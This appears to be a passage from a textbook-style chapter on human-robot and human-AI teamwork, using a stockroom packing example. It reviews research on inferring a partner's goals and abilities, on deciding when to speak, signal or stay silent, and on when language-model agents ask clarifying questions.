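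Neither method necessarily gives the agent a belief about what its current partner is trying to do. The agent learns responses that worked with its training partners. These may be enough for a soup-making game, but they give a stockroom robot nothing it can use in a different task.

#### Shared task hierarchies

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspected that these agents lacked the common way of dividing a task into parts that people have. Two cooks who have never met both think in terms of subtasks like "fetch an onion" and "serve the soup", and they coordinate on those rather than on single steps. The researchers gave their agent the same structure. A Manager chooses among 12 subtasks, such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in the pot, and a Worker learns the movements that carry out the chosen subtask.

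One version of the hierarchical agent trained with an imitation of human players, and another trained with a fictitious co-play population. Each was compared with an ordinary agent that had the same training partners and the same 48 hours of training. After exclusions, 47 people took part in the first comparison and 24 in the second. Each person played 80-second rounds with both agents in five kitchens. The hierarchical agents scored at least 18% more with people, and people preferred them in 58% and 65% of the pairings. Participants also rated them as easier to understand and more cooperative.

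A plausible explanation for the gain is that people could predict the agents better, because each movement belonged to a subtask they recognised. It is less likely that the agents predicted people better, because they had no explicit model of what their partner was doing. The researchers leave that to future work. Greater skill at the game may also explain some of the gain. When the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen and let every agent play with a copy of itself, the agents with the hierarchy averaged 112 and 127 points, while the ordinary ones averaged 11 and 9.

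Agents that had trained with the imitation of human players generally scored lower than those from fictitious co-play, yet people rated them higher on every question. This suggests that an agent can score lower and still be easier to cooperate with.

In the stockroom, it would help the agent to predict the person's next step in units the person would recognise, such as "fetch", "wrap" and "seal". Somebody has to write that list, and it has to match how the person divides the work.

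#### What the partner can do

If the person never takes anything from the top shelf, they may prefer to leave it to the robot, or they may be unable to reach it. The difference matters when the robot plans tomorrow's orders, because the person can help with that shelf under pressure only if they are able to reach it.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, developed an agent that estimates such limits. It generates many hypothetical partners, each with a different list of things they can and cannot do. For each one, it works out how the team would have done the last task, then keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. In a simulated household, the agent identified its partner's limits almost perfectly within five tasks.

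Real people's capabilities were harder to infer. Fifteen participants each played 15 rounds of a cooking game that stopped them from doing certain things, such as handling vegetables. The original method compared their play with a single best plan for each list. It got between 46% and 75% of the ten capabilities wrong, depending on which limits the game imposed, because people did not follow the order in that plan. A version that allowed up to 50 different plans for each list cut the error to between 27% and 39%.

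Even with a correct list of the person's limits, the robot would not know what the person will do next. In the action model, a known limit sets the probability of some actions to zero but does not determine which of the others the person will choose. Tisnikar and colleagues saw this in their simulated kitchen, where an agent with better estimates gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but two of the three kinds of partner still had to correct it about as often.

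#### Routines and language models

Some systems learn a person's routines instead of inferring their goals. If the person always seals boxes just before the courier comes at four o'clock, the robot can predict the sealing without working out which order the boxes belong to. Patel and Chernova see a trade-off between this approach and goal inference. A robot that infers goals often reaches a confident prediction too late to help, whereas a robot that has learned only the routine cannot use the reason behind each action, so it may still have the tape ready at four when the courier comes at three.

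A language model might infer the reasons behind people's actions, which routines don't capture, because it has been trained on many descriptions of why people do things. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, tested six such models on records of 25 pairs of people. In each pair, one person had a map showing a route and used text chat to help the other draw it on a map without one. Afterwards, the participants labelled their 2,987 actions with what they had been doing, what they thought their partner understood, and how clear the team's goal was. The labels helped predict people's behaviour, but the models had limited success in inferring the participants' reasoning on their own. A robot in a stockroom would not have such labels, because people don't annotate their actions as they pack.

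### Observing a partner or predicting one

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting a partner's next step helps language-model agents that can already see what the partner is doing. They used 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. A robot and a simulated human worked together on each task, and separate copies of the same language model planned for them. The two could not exchange plans or other messages, and each had to find the objects in the house for itself.

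The researchers switched three features on and off in every combination:

- **Observing:** when the two agents were in the same room, each received a short description of the other's visible activity, such as picking up an apple.
- **Sharing:** when they were in the same room, they pooled what they knew about where objects were and what state they were in.
- **Predicting:** before choosing its own action, each agent had to name its partner's next one.

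Four models served as the planner in turn, for a total of 32 runs. The table shows how observing affected wasted effort (the proportion of actions that moved things unnecessarily) and how predicting affected the proportion of tasks completed. In each case, the other two features were off.

| Planner | Wasted effort without observing | Wasted effort with observing | Success without predicting | Success with predicting |
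|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 33.0% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 28.1% | 82.3% | 75.2% |

Observing reduced wasted effort for all four planners. Sharing mostly saved time, shortening tasks by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek while barely changing their success. For the smallest model, sharing without observing was the worst combination, with success down to 54.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model could not connect changes to its partner because objects appeared in its records with no sign of who had moved them. The same could happen in a stockroom if the inventory shows that a mug has left the shelf but not who took it.

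Adding prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The exception was the smallest model with sharing but no observing, where success rose by 1.9 points. Each combination ran once, and the uncertainty on a difference between two runs is about two points, so the smallest drops could be noise. A drop in 15 of 16 comparisons is hard to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons share tasks and models and are not fully independent.

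Szlatincsán and colleagues think that agents told to predict their partner's actions were worse at helping because they committed too early. An agent that predicted its partner would carry the last plate could treat the plate as dealt with and move on, leaving it on the table if the prediction was wrong. The agents did not collide more, since wasted effort fell with predicting in 11 of the 16 comparisons. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, because the loss of success shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4 as its robot received more information and predicted better. The link was less clear for the other models. The instruction to predict also lengthened the prompt and added a description of the partner's possible actions, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of predicting.

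### Recognising an action and predicting the next one

Suppose the person is carrying a mug to the bench. A robot that reports "carrying a mug to the bench" has recognised the current action. To predict the next one, it would have to work out whether the person will wrap the mug, put it straight in the box or set it down and go back for another. Recognising the current action is enough to stop the robot from fetching the same mug, but it would have to predict the wrapping to have the tissue paper ready.

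Studies can easily confuse predicting a teammate's next action with recognizing its current one, because teammates rarely start their actions at the same moment. When one agent makes its prediction, the other is usually partway through an action. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored every prediction twice. Under lenient scoring, a prediction was correct if it matched either the partner's current action or its next one. Under strict scoring, it had to match the next one. Accuracy at naming the type of action was on average 36.5% lower under strict scoring. For the larger Llama model, the benefit of observing the partner fell from about 14 percentage points to about 7.

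The best strict accuracy was 35.4%, with 9 or 14 types of action to choose from. When the researchers gave the two Llama models complete knowledge of every object in the house, the best accuracy rose to 45.9%, but predicting still lowered success. The case for strict scoring applies to any model, but these four planners were well behind the strongest language models of late 2026, so their low scores don't show the limit of what language models can do.

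### What a simulated human cannot show

The simulated human in these household tasks was another copy of the planner. This may have made prediction easier than with a person, because an agent could guess its partner's next action by working out what it would do itself. The simulated human also never got tired, changed its mind partway through a task or resented the robot for acting first. It had no history with the robot, so it could not have learned the robot's habits. A real person might compensate for the robot's bad predictions, or might stop relying on it.

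Designers should still be concerned that in most runs, the robot finished its share first and left the simulated human working alone. Only the human could do some jobs, such as cleaning and filling things, and these often came at the end. The instructions also described the human as the one who gave the task. A real person may not divide the work the same way, but a stockroom robot could easily pack more items than the person and still leave every fragile item to them.

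Patel and Chernova found another problem with artificial partners. Researchers often test helpful robots against recordings of people, or against simulated people who don't react to what the robot does. When Patel and Chernova used a simulated person who adapted to the robot instead, the best earlier methods did far worse, and some created more work than they saved. Their own method, which infers goals from past observation, held up better. Their adaptive person was also simulated, by a language model, so the result shows that adaptation matters but not how real people adapt. As in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen, a gain with a partner that follows fixed rules may not carry over to people.

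### What to do with a prediction

A prediction of 0.63 that the person will want tissue paper does not settle what the robot should do. It could bring the paper to the bench, wrap the next item itself, or simply keep clear of the drawer where the paper is. Patel and Chernova judge such choices by comparing what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it:

net benefit = Δ*V* − Δ*C*

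Here Δ*V* is the change in the value of what the person gets done, and Δ*C* is the change in the total cost of the work, including any effort spent undoing the robot's mistakes.

Some invented times show how the value of acting on this prediction depends on the kind of help. Suppose bringing the paper saves the person 40 seconds if they want it and adds 5 seconds if they have to push it aside. The expected saving is 0.63 × 40 − 0.37 × 5, or about 23 seconds. Suppose wrapping the item saves 60 seconds if the robot is right but adds 120 if the person has to unwrap it and start again. The expected result is 0.63 × 60 − 0.37 × 120, a loss of about 7 seconds. Wrapping saves time on average only if the probability is above two thirds. A robot can therefore prepare based on a fairly weak prediction if the person can easily ignore the preparation.

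Keeping out of the way seems even safer. If the robot expects the person to come down the left aisle, it can start in the right one, and a wrong guess means only a short detour. But the household tasks show that yielding can go wrong when the robot also marks a job as done. It can leave the last mug for the person to pack, as long as it checks later that the mug is in the box. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend treating predictions as hypotheses and confirming them by observation before acting on them.

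#### Getting the person to reveal the goal

The robot can arrange the work so that the person's actions reveal sooner which order they are working on. Both orders need a box, a liner and tape. If the robot leaves these for the person to fetch, it may watch several trips without learning whether the order is A or B. If it fetches them itself, the person's next trip has to be for an item, and the aisle they choose shows which order it is.

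Ghose and colleagues call a situation like this a critical decision point, and they measure how revealing it is by how much the goals disagree about the next action. For two goals, one such measure is

*D* = ½ × sum over actions of |*P*(action | A) − *P*(action | B)|

If the person would fetch the liner next under either goal, *D* is 0. If all the shared items are already on the bench, the person turns left with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, and right with probability 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B, so *D* is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6.

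One robot looks up to four moves ahead and favours actions that are useful for many goals and likely to lead the person to a choice that reveals their goal. Both criteria matter, because a robot that acts only to gain information may fetch an onion just to see how the person reacts, which creates extra work when the onion has to be put back.

They tested the new method with 30 recipes for meals such as stews, smoothies and parfaits, many of which begin with the same steps. A simulated person and the robot took turns, and a recipe needed 18.7 steps on average. The pair took 0.70 extra steps with the new method, compared with between 7.02 and 11.0 for three other methods, one of which mainly sought information. In two trials with a real robot arm, the new method took one and three extra steps, while the others took between seven and ten.

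These are large differences, but the conditions were favourable. The robot had the full list of recipes, and the simulated person never made a mistake or changed their mind. In the trials with the real arm, one of the researchers played the human partner and described each action aloud so the robot did not have to interpret it from video. How ordinary people would respond is unknown. The basic tactic still carries little risk in a stockroom, because the person needs the box and the tape whichever order they chose.

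#### When help is unwelcome

Measuring time doesn't capture how people feel about being helped. Patel and Chernova cite user studies in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits to one that needed constant instruction. But people can take unrequested help as a comment on their ability.

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments on how full-time workers in the United States react to unrequested help. In the first, 761 participants imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, and others imagined being offered help they had not asked for. The helper was either a colleague called Taylor or ChatGPT. Participants rated how much the helper threatened their sense of themselves, for instance by making them question their competence.

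Participants found ChatGPT's help more threatening when they had not asked for it than when they had, with average ratings of 2.70 and 2.37. They were also less willing to accept it, at 4.91 compared with 5.43. The effect on threat was much larger for Taylor, the human colleague, whose ratings rose from 1.83 to 2.83. ChatGPT was more threatening than Taylor when participants had asked for help, and about equally threatening when they had not. The lack of a request therefore explains only a small part of the discomfort with AI help.

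In the second experiment, offering help first was no less threatening than helping without asking. The 571 participants imagined an AI add-on for presentation software that waited for a request, offered to help, or sent a finished draft without asking. Both the offer and the unrequested draft were more threatening than help on request, with average threat ratings of 2.93, 2.84 and 2.47, respectively.

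These figures are not direct evidence about the stockroom. Participants only read about the help, and a client presentation puts a person's competence on display in a way that packing mugs may not. Both unrequested versions also arrived as a message announcing the help. The study did not test unannounced help, such as moving the tape closer while the person is away from the bench, which may feel quite different.

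Harari and Amir suggest letting people set how much initiative a system takes, perhaps varying it by task, and making its help easy to postpone or undo. The stockroom robot could begin by fetching only the boxes and tape, and leave the wrapping until the person asks for it.

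## Choosing between silence, a visible signal and a message

After watching the person turn into the left aisle and pick up a mug, the robot had a belief of 0.89 that they were packing order A. The remaining probability, about 0.11, was that they were packing B, the order the robot was about to start. The robot could start on B silently, move in a way that showed the person which order it had taken, or say something first. Speaking makes a clash less likely, but it takes time and attention from both of them.

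### The rule in STEAM

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) gave software agents a rule for weighing these drawbacks. The rule is part of STEAM, a general teamwork program that Tambe tested on simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players. Earlier versions of the pilots followed coordination instructions written for particular situations and failed in unforeseen ones. In one case, a commander broke off an attack and flew back to base, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.

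Suppose an agent learns that a shared task is over and has to decide whether to tell its teammates. The rule uses four quantities:

- *B* is the value to the team of ending the task together.
- *τ* is the probability that the teammates don't already know.
- *M* is the cost of the miscoordination that follows if they don't.
- *C* is the cost of sending a message.

If the agent says nothing, the team gets *B* when everyone already knows and *B* − *M* when they don't. If it speaks, everyone knows, but the team pays for the message:

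value of silence = (1 − *τ*) × *B* + *τ* × (*B* − *M*) = *B* − *τ* × *M*

value of a message = *B* − *C*

*B* appears in both and cancels, so the agent should speak when

*τ* × *M* > *C*

Tambe's pilots therefore don't announce each waypoint in clear weather, because the others can probably see it and little goes wrong if they can't. They do announce enemy tanks, because even though the others have probably seen them, the consequences are serious if they haven't.

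In the stockroom, *τ* is the chance that the person is packing B without realising that the robot is about to do the same. That chance is one in nine, or about 0.11. If duplicated work wastes 60 seconds, the expected loss from staying silent is 6.7 seconds, so a message that takes 10 seconds is not worth sending. If the robot is about to seal the box and undoing the mistake would take 240 seconds, the expected loss is 26.7 seconds, and the robot should speak. The message is worth sending when the mistake would waste more than 90 seconds.

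These figures cover only duplicated work. When the robot considered that the person might be restocking, its belief in B fell to 0.08, but it also put a 0.25 probability on nobody packing A. If that gap would lose 60 seconds, as a duplicate does, the expected loss from silence is (0.08 + 0.25) × 60, or about 20 seconds. The same message is now worth sending, even though a duplicate is less likely.

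#### When the news is uncertain

An agent often has to decide whether to report something that may turn out not to matter. Tambe adds *δ*, the probability that the event really does end or spoil the shared task, and *N*, the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The agent should then speak when

*δ* × *τ* × *M* > *C* + (1 − *δ*) × *N*

Suppose the robot's gripper has started to slip, with a 0.3 chance that it won't be able to finish B. The person probably hasn't noticed (*τ* = 0.9), and an unfinished order would waste 240 seconds. The left side is 0.3 × 0.9 × 240, or about 65 seconds. If the robot announces that it can't finish B, the person may drop A and take over unnecessarily, wasting 100 seconds. With a 10-second message, the right side is 10 + 0.7 × 100, or 80 seconds, so the announcement isn't worth making.

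STEAM has a milder message for this case, which reports a threat to the task without ending the task. The robot could say, "My gripper is slipping, so I may need help with B." Tambe sets the nuisance cost of such a warning to zero but assumes it helps less than a definite statement. If this reduces the benefit by 20 seconds, the warning is still better than silence by about 35 seconds (65 − 10 − 20).

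STEAM applied the formulas only roughly, using low, medium and high values, with costs supplied by its designers. Its estimate of *τ* was based on the assumption that agents in the same place could see the same things. This is reasonable for identical simulated helicopters, but a robot with a camera above the bench may see both boxes while the person, facing the shelves, sees neither.

### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

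Tambe tested the rule by giving the same attack mission to three teams of four helicopters. The balanced team used the rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. Tambe ran them under six sets of conditions, varying factors such as visibility, the penalty for sending a message and who could hear which radio channel.

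The balanced team completed its mission every time. It sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them rose, and more when poor visibility meant pilots could no longer assume that everyone had seen a waypoint. The cautious team also succeeded, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, it could no longer run in real time on the computer Tambe gave each team.

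The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position, even in normal conditions. It had withheld a message that its teammates very probably needed, because going without it would do only medium harm. Under the rule, the team would have multiplied that probability by the harm and sent the message. When Tambe let all the pilots hear a radio channel that had been private to the commander, the reckless team got past this point but was then stranded at the battle position for lack of other messages.

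In a different mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team did well with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. Tambe concluded that the balanced team could have sent fewer messages. But when the transports arrived late at the meeting point, the balanced team coped and the reckless team did not. A trial in which everything goes to plan can therefore make a team that communicates dangerously little look efficient, and a stockroom robot may have managed without messages only because no courier has been late.

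### Looking further ahead

STEAM assigns each shared task a single penalty for miscoordination, but the actual harm depends on when the parties notice the mistake. When both start on B, they lose a few seconds if they notice at the first item, but several minutes if they notice after the robot has sealed the box. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) replaces the fixed penalty with an expected loss over everything that could happen next.

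In their example, an armed escort helicopter and a lightly armed transport helicopter cross territory with a hidden enemy radar. The transport flies low and slowly until it learns that the radar is gone. After destroying the radar, the escort has to decide whether to tell the transport. The message is valuable if the transport still has far to go, but nearly worthless if it is about to arrive. With one value each for *τ* and *M*, STEAM either always sends the message or never does.

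The more exact rule is to speak when

expected reward after speaking − expected reward after silence ≥ expected cost of the message

The escort works out the left side by considering every past sequence of events that fits what it has observed, which gives a probability for each thing the transport might know. For each possibility, it adds up the rewards over every possible future, with and without the message. The number of sequences grows as (*S* × *O*)ᵀ, where *S* is the number of states of the world, *O* is the number of combined observations the team can make and *T* is the number of time steps. With 10 states and 5 observations, there are 2,500 sequences over two steps and more than 15 billion over six. STEAM's rule takes the same short time regardless of the size of the problem.

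Pynadath and Tambe measured how much reward STEAM's shortcut loses as they varied the penalty for sending a message and the transport's chance of seeing the radar destroyed. The table shows how much reward each policy lost compared with the more exact rule, on a scale where the largest message penalty is 1.

| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always announce | 0.161 | 1.000 |
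| Never announce | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low penalty | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium penalty | 0.083 | 0.587 |

STEAM cut the average loss by about half or more, though it still did badly in some conditions. It tended to send too many messages when each one carried a high penalty and the transport was unlikely to observe the event itself.

In this small problem, the more exact rule took less than five seconds to compute, but it considers only whether the escort should speak at the moment it learns that the radar has been destroyed. Pynadath and Tambe also searched for the best overall policy, in which the escort could speak at any time. The search took more than 150 minutes and improved the reward by only 0.011 on average, but it found a useful tactic. When the transport had a good chance of seeing the radar destroyed, the escort waited one step, checked from the transport's progress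 whether it was still flying slowly, and spoke only if it was.

A stockroom robot could use this tactic without the search. It could put the first item into B's box and watch where the person goes next. If they fetch something found only in A, the robot can stay quiet, but if they reach for an item on B's list, it can speak up. Waiting is safe here because a clash over one item does little harm.

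In general, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy for a team whose members have partial views and incur a penalty for each message. Without that penalty, each agent could report everything it observed, and the problem would be no harder than planning for a single agent. Software agents on a fast network can come close to sharing everything, but a person packing an order cannot also listen to everything a robot's sensors pick up.

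### What a question costs a person

Both rules treat the cost of a message as known, but for a human teammate it has to be measured. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure it with 30 participants aged 18 to 22. Each participant memorised ten words, then walked to one of several workstations and wrote them down. Each station needed a different pen, and a robot controlled by a hidden operator had to bring the right one. In 15 of the 16 trials, the robot stopped to ask where the participant was going.

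Participants recalled about 7.5 of the ten words with or without the robot's questions. Only one of 27 comparisons showed a significant drop. When the robot asked from five metres away, a smaller share of the words participants wrote down was correct. The memory test may have been too coarse to detect a small effect, although it did detect that some word lists were harder than others.

Participants nevertheless rated the robot as less helpful whenever it asked a question, typically by less than a point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from five metres or asked an open question, "What station are you going to?" Asking whether they were going to a particular station did not have this effect. Whether the question came at the start or midway also made no significant difference.

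Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the drop in ratings. The trial without a question always came first, when participants were fresh. The robot also brought the right pen whatever they answered, so they may have seen little point in the question. A packer might rate a question higher if it had just saved them from filling the same box twice.

The exchange itself took about five seconds. If a question in the stockroom takes 5 seconds rather than 10, it is worth asking even when a duplicate would waste only 60 seconds, since the expected loss from silence is then 6.7 seconds. That calculation leaves out the drop in perceived helpfulness, which could matter more if the robot asks forty times a day. The robot can make its questions less of a burden by coming close before it speaks and asking "Are you packing A?" instead of "Which order are you packing?" Mannem and colleagues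 suggest asking early, while the person is nearby, to avoid asking from a distance later.

### Choosing what to say

A robot that has decided to speak still has to pick a message. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, decide both questions at once by asking how much a piece of information would change someone's plan. Their system, whose name stands for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment, tries to bring the two parties' beliefs into line only where the difference affects the goal. It scores each fact the robot could share as

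score = KL(person's plan with the fact ‖ person's plan without it) − *C*

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *C* is again the cost of communicating. To score a question, the system compares the robot's own plan with and without the answer in the same way. Silence scores zero, and the robot chooses the highest-scoring option.

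Suppose the person needs tape, which somebody has moved from the drawer to the bench. Without being told, they would look in the drawer with probability 0.9 and on the bench with probability 0.1. If they knew, these probabilities would be reversed. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.76

With *C* set at 0.5, the message scores 1.26, so the robot speaks. If the person were already 80% likely to try the bench, the divergence would be 0.04, so the robot would stay silent.

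The score measures how much a plan changes, not how much the change is worth. A fact that saves the person two steps can score as high as one that stops them missing the courier. Ying and colleagues use the score as a stand-in for a remark's effect on the whole task, which is hard to calculate. STEAM does account for the harm a mistake would do, but someone has to estimate that harm in advance.

Ying and colleagues first tested GOMA with simulated people. In a version of *Overcooked*, the two players worked in separate rooms and had to finish hot dishes at the same time. The total penalty for actions, messages and cold food averaged 58 with GOMA, 65 with no communication, and 72 with a robot that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked for updates. That robot's messages hurt performance more than they helped, much as the agent's messages seem to have done in the burger kitchen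 of Zhang and colleagues.

They then had 12 people do household tasks in an online simulator with several assistants, one of which mentioned objects at random. This had been slightly better than silence with simulated people, because some of the remarks happened to be useful, but it was no better with real people, because they stopped paying attention. STEAM's rule gives each message its own penalty, so it doesn't account for how a pointless remark makes the next one less likely to work.

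Participants rated GOMA highest and thought it understood their goals better than an assistant built on a language model did, although both inferred goals by the same method. The language-model assistant talked mainly about its own progress, whereas GOMA told people where to find things they needed. The study had only twelve participants, and Ying and colleagues have not tested the system on a physical robot, where the noise and movement of real work would make its remarks harder to notice.

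### Signalling by acting

A robot can also inform the person without interrupting them, by working in a way that shows which goal it is pursuing. Roboticists call this legible action. It falls between silence and a message because the robot chooses the action partly for what the person will conclude from it, but the action still gets some packing done. A light that flashed "B" would count as a message because it does no packing, even though the person could read it at a glance.

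The distinction between legible and predictable action is often traced to a 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa. A robot's action is predictable if *P*(action | goal) is high, meaning that someone who knows the robot's goal would expect the action. It is legible if *P*(goal | action) is high, meaning that someone who sees the action can tell what the goal is.

The most predictable move may not be legible at all. Imagine that most packing jobs start at a middle shelf that holds items for both orders. A robot packing either A or B would go there first with probability 0.70. If it is packing B, it goes first to the right aisle with probability 0.28, compared with 0.02 if it is packing A. For an observer who starts out undecided between the two,

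*P*(B | middle shelf) = 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.70) = 0.50

*P*(B | right aisle) = 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.02) = 0.93

The person would expect a robot packing B to go to the middle shelf, but doing so gives them no information about which order the robot has taken. Going to the right aisle is less expected but much more informative. Once the person knows the robot has B, the detour has no further use, and the robot should return to its usual sequence so that they can predict what it will do.

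#### Guiding people without telling them

In *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2021) tested whether people pick up on such signals. They recruited 100 adults online in Japan and analysed results from 97. Each participant worked with an agent to trap one of two targets in a maze by approaching it from both sides. The better target was hard for a person to identify but easy for the agent to calculate.

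Participants played with three kinds of agent. A supportive agent helped chase whichever target the person seemed to be chasing. An explicit guide showed the person the better target. An implicit guide displayed no target, and chose its path by assuming that the person would use Bayes' rule to infer its target from its movements, much as the stockroom robot infers the person's order.

The agent could start through the maze on any of three paths. The central path was the shortest route to either target, and the outer paths were detours that an implicit guide could use to reveal its choice of target.

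Participants caught the better target far more often with either guide than with the supportive agent. Nakahashi and Yamada found no significant difference between the two guides, even though nobody had told participants that the implicit guide's movements contained a hint. Participants felt they had more initiative with the implicit guide than with the explicit one.

The favourable result depended partly on the maze, which had only two targets and did not let anyone turn back. In a real stockroom, a robot that turns the wrong way may just be avoiding a trolley. It is also unclear what the ratings of initiative measured. Participants did not report finding the implicit guide's target any more easily than the supportive agent's, so some may have followed its lead without noticing, and felt more in control without being so. This matters little when the robot is only claiming a box, but more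 if it is steering the person towards work it would otherwise have to do.

#### When people miss the signal

Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, tried the idea with a physical robot. Thirty people carried an object to one of four points in a room, where the robot came to meet them. Sometimes the robot simply approached the person or the place where it predicted they would be. In its proactive mode, it headed for a position between the person's predicted destination and the meeting point closest to itself:

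robot's target = *γ* × closest point + (1 − *γ*) × predicted destination

The weight *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on which way the robot and the person are heading. When *γ* is high, the robot drives towards its preferred point, and the person can see it doing so. If the person kept walking elsewhere, the robot could slow down and ask aloud which point they wanted.

The two middle points were closest to the robot. In 54% of the trials that ended there, people had started towards an outer point and changed course to match the robot. The robot gave way in 30% and had to ask in 16%. People can evidently read such movements, and participants reported that the robot had influenced their decisions. But these percentages exclude trials that ended elsewhere, so they don't show how often the signal worked overall.

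The signal was also slow. Trials in the proactive mode took 8.3 seconds longer on average, more than the roughly five seconds that a spoken question took in the experiment by Mannem and colleagues. The tasks differ, and the robot moved at no more than 0.35 metres per second, but designers should not assume that a silent signal is faster than a short question. Participants did not seem to mind the delay, as they rated the robot's speed the same in every mode and rated the proactive mode higher for fluency.

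The robot also should not expect people to signal back. Mannem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working in a team did not choose routes that would make their destinations clear. For example, a packer who takes the shortest route to a shared shelf is probably trying to save steps rather than signal where they are going.

### Showing the robot's estimate

The robot could also display its current belief, such as "You: order A, 89%," on a small screen by the bench. This is a message, but the person doesn't have to answer it.

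Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, tested a display of this kind with people who shared control of a robot arm. The person steered with a gamepad, and the arm took over more of the movement as its confidence about which object they wanted increased. In trials with 25 people online and 10 in person, participants steered less when a screen showed the robot's belief as percentages. Hoegerman and colleagues report that people gave up control when the robot was right and were more likely to step in when it was wrong.

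The researchers used this finding to change how the arm interprets its user. When the arm displays the goal it has inferred, a person who stops steering gives evidence that the goal is correct, whereas without the display that person might be satisfied or might be unsure what the arm is doing. In a second study, 12 people completed three kitchen tasks and steered less when the arm used this evidence than when it only displayed the goal.

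A display could make silence informative in the stockroom too, because it gives the person something to object to. Suppose a person who sees the display would correct it 80% of the time when it is wrong and object to it 2% of the time when it is right. If they always look at the screen and say nothing, the robot's belief in A rises from 0.89 to about 0.98. If they look only half the time, their silence raises it to about 0.93. If a rack hides the screen, their silence gives the robot no evidence about A, and its belief should stay at 0.89.

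### Comparing the three options

Tambe's rule extends easily to visible signals. A signal's benefit is the expected loss from silence multiplied by the chance that the person notices and understands the signal. Suppose the robot's detour to the right aisle takes 4 seconds and works 70% of the time, while a spoken message takes 10 seconds and always works. The chance that the person is packing B is still one in nine. The table shows the expected saving compared with giving neither a signal nor a message.

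| Cost of duplicated work | Visible signal | Message | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 30 seconds | −1.7 seconds | −6.7 seconds | Silence |
| 60 seconds | 0.7 seconds | −3.3 seconds | Visible signal |
| 240 seconds | 14.7 seconds | 16.7 seconds | Message |

The result in the middle row depends on the assumptions. If the person notices the detour only half the time, the detour loses about 0.7 seconds and silence is best again. If a short question takes 5 seconds, asking is better than the detour in that row as well. The last row shows why a signal that usually works may not be enough before the robot seals a box. The robot can also combine the options by signalling first and asking only if the person's behaviour does not change, as the robot in the study by Bo and colleagues did.

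### When language-model agents ask questions

Robots and software assistants increasingly rely on language models to decide when to ask a question. Researchers have recently tested these models mainly on computer tasks with incomplete instructions, where the agent can ask the user or guess.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with a vague or missing goal, context or constraint. Five models attempted each version three times through each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its information and runs its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

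An unclear goal cut the agents' task completion by 57 percentage points. An unclear constraint reduced completion by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73. In the stockroom, a robot with an unclear constraint would pack all of order B, including the glasses, because nobody mentioned that the person handles glass.

The agents' questions received no answers in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average on the complete instructions. For example, if an agent asked in 30% of its runs, and complete instructions would have raised success in those runs by 50 percentage points, the overall gain would be 15 points. Their estimates suggest that answers could help agents complete work they had left unfinished but would not prevent most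 constraint violations. Huang and colleagues assumed that the user would supply everything that was missing.

Answers probably help so little with constraints because it is hard to ask about a rule without knowing it exists. Dave had the same difficulty with the handouts for the Vienna presentation. Better questions from the robot may therefore do little to protect the glasses, and the person or designer has to state the rule in advance. Huang and colleagues also found that how often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models, which suggests designers can change it without training a new model.

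Some agents don't ask for missing information even when they would get an answer. In an experiment described in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), an agent received the full instructions if it asked about a missing part of its goal. In some of the failures the researchers inspected, the agent put an object in the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

Other agents ask for clarification but do it poorly. *LHAW* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. Newer models have replaced these, so the figures may no longer hold. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. Across all the models, agents asked for too little in 26% of the trials with questions, and in 48% of those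 where the task failed. Poor questions may explain why the agents did not recover their usual performance even though the simulated user was ready to clear up any ambiguity. However, harder tasks could also have caused both the poor questions and the failures.

Training can improve how well an agent judges when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary for about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. The second figure is more useful because an agent that questioned every instruction would score 100% on the first. Methods that asked at similar rates differed widely in how well they judged when to ask.

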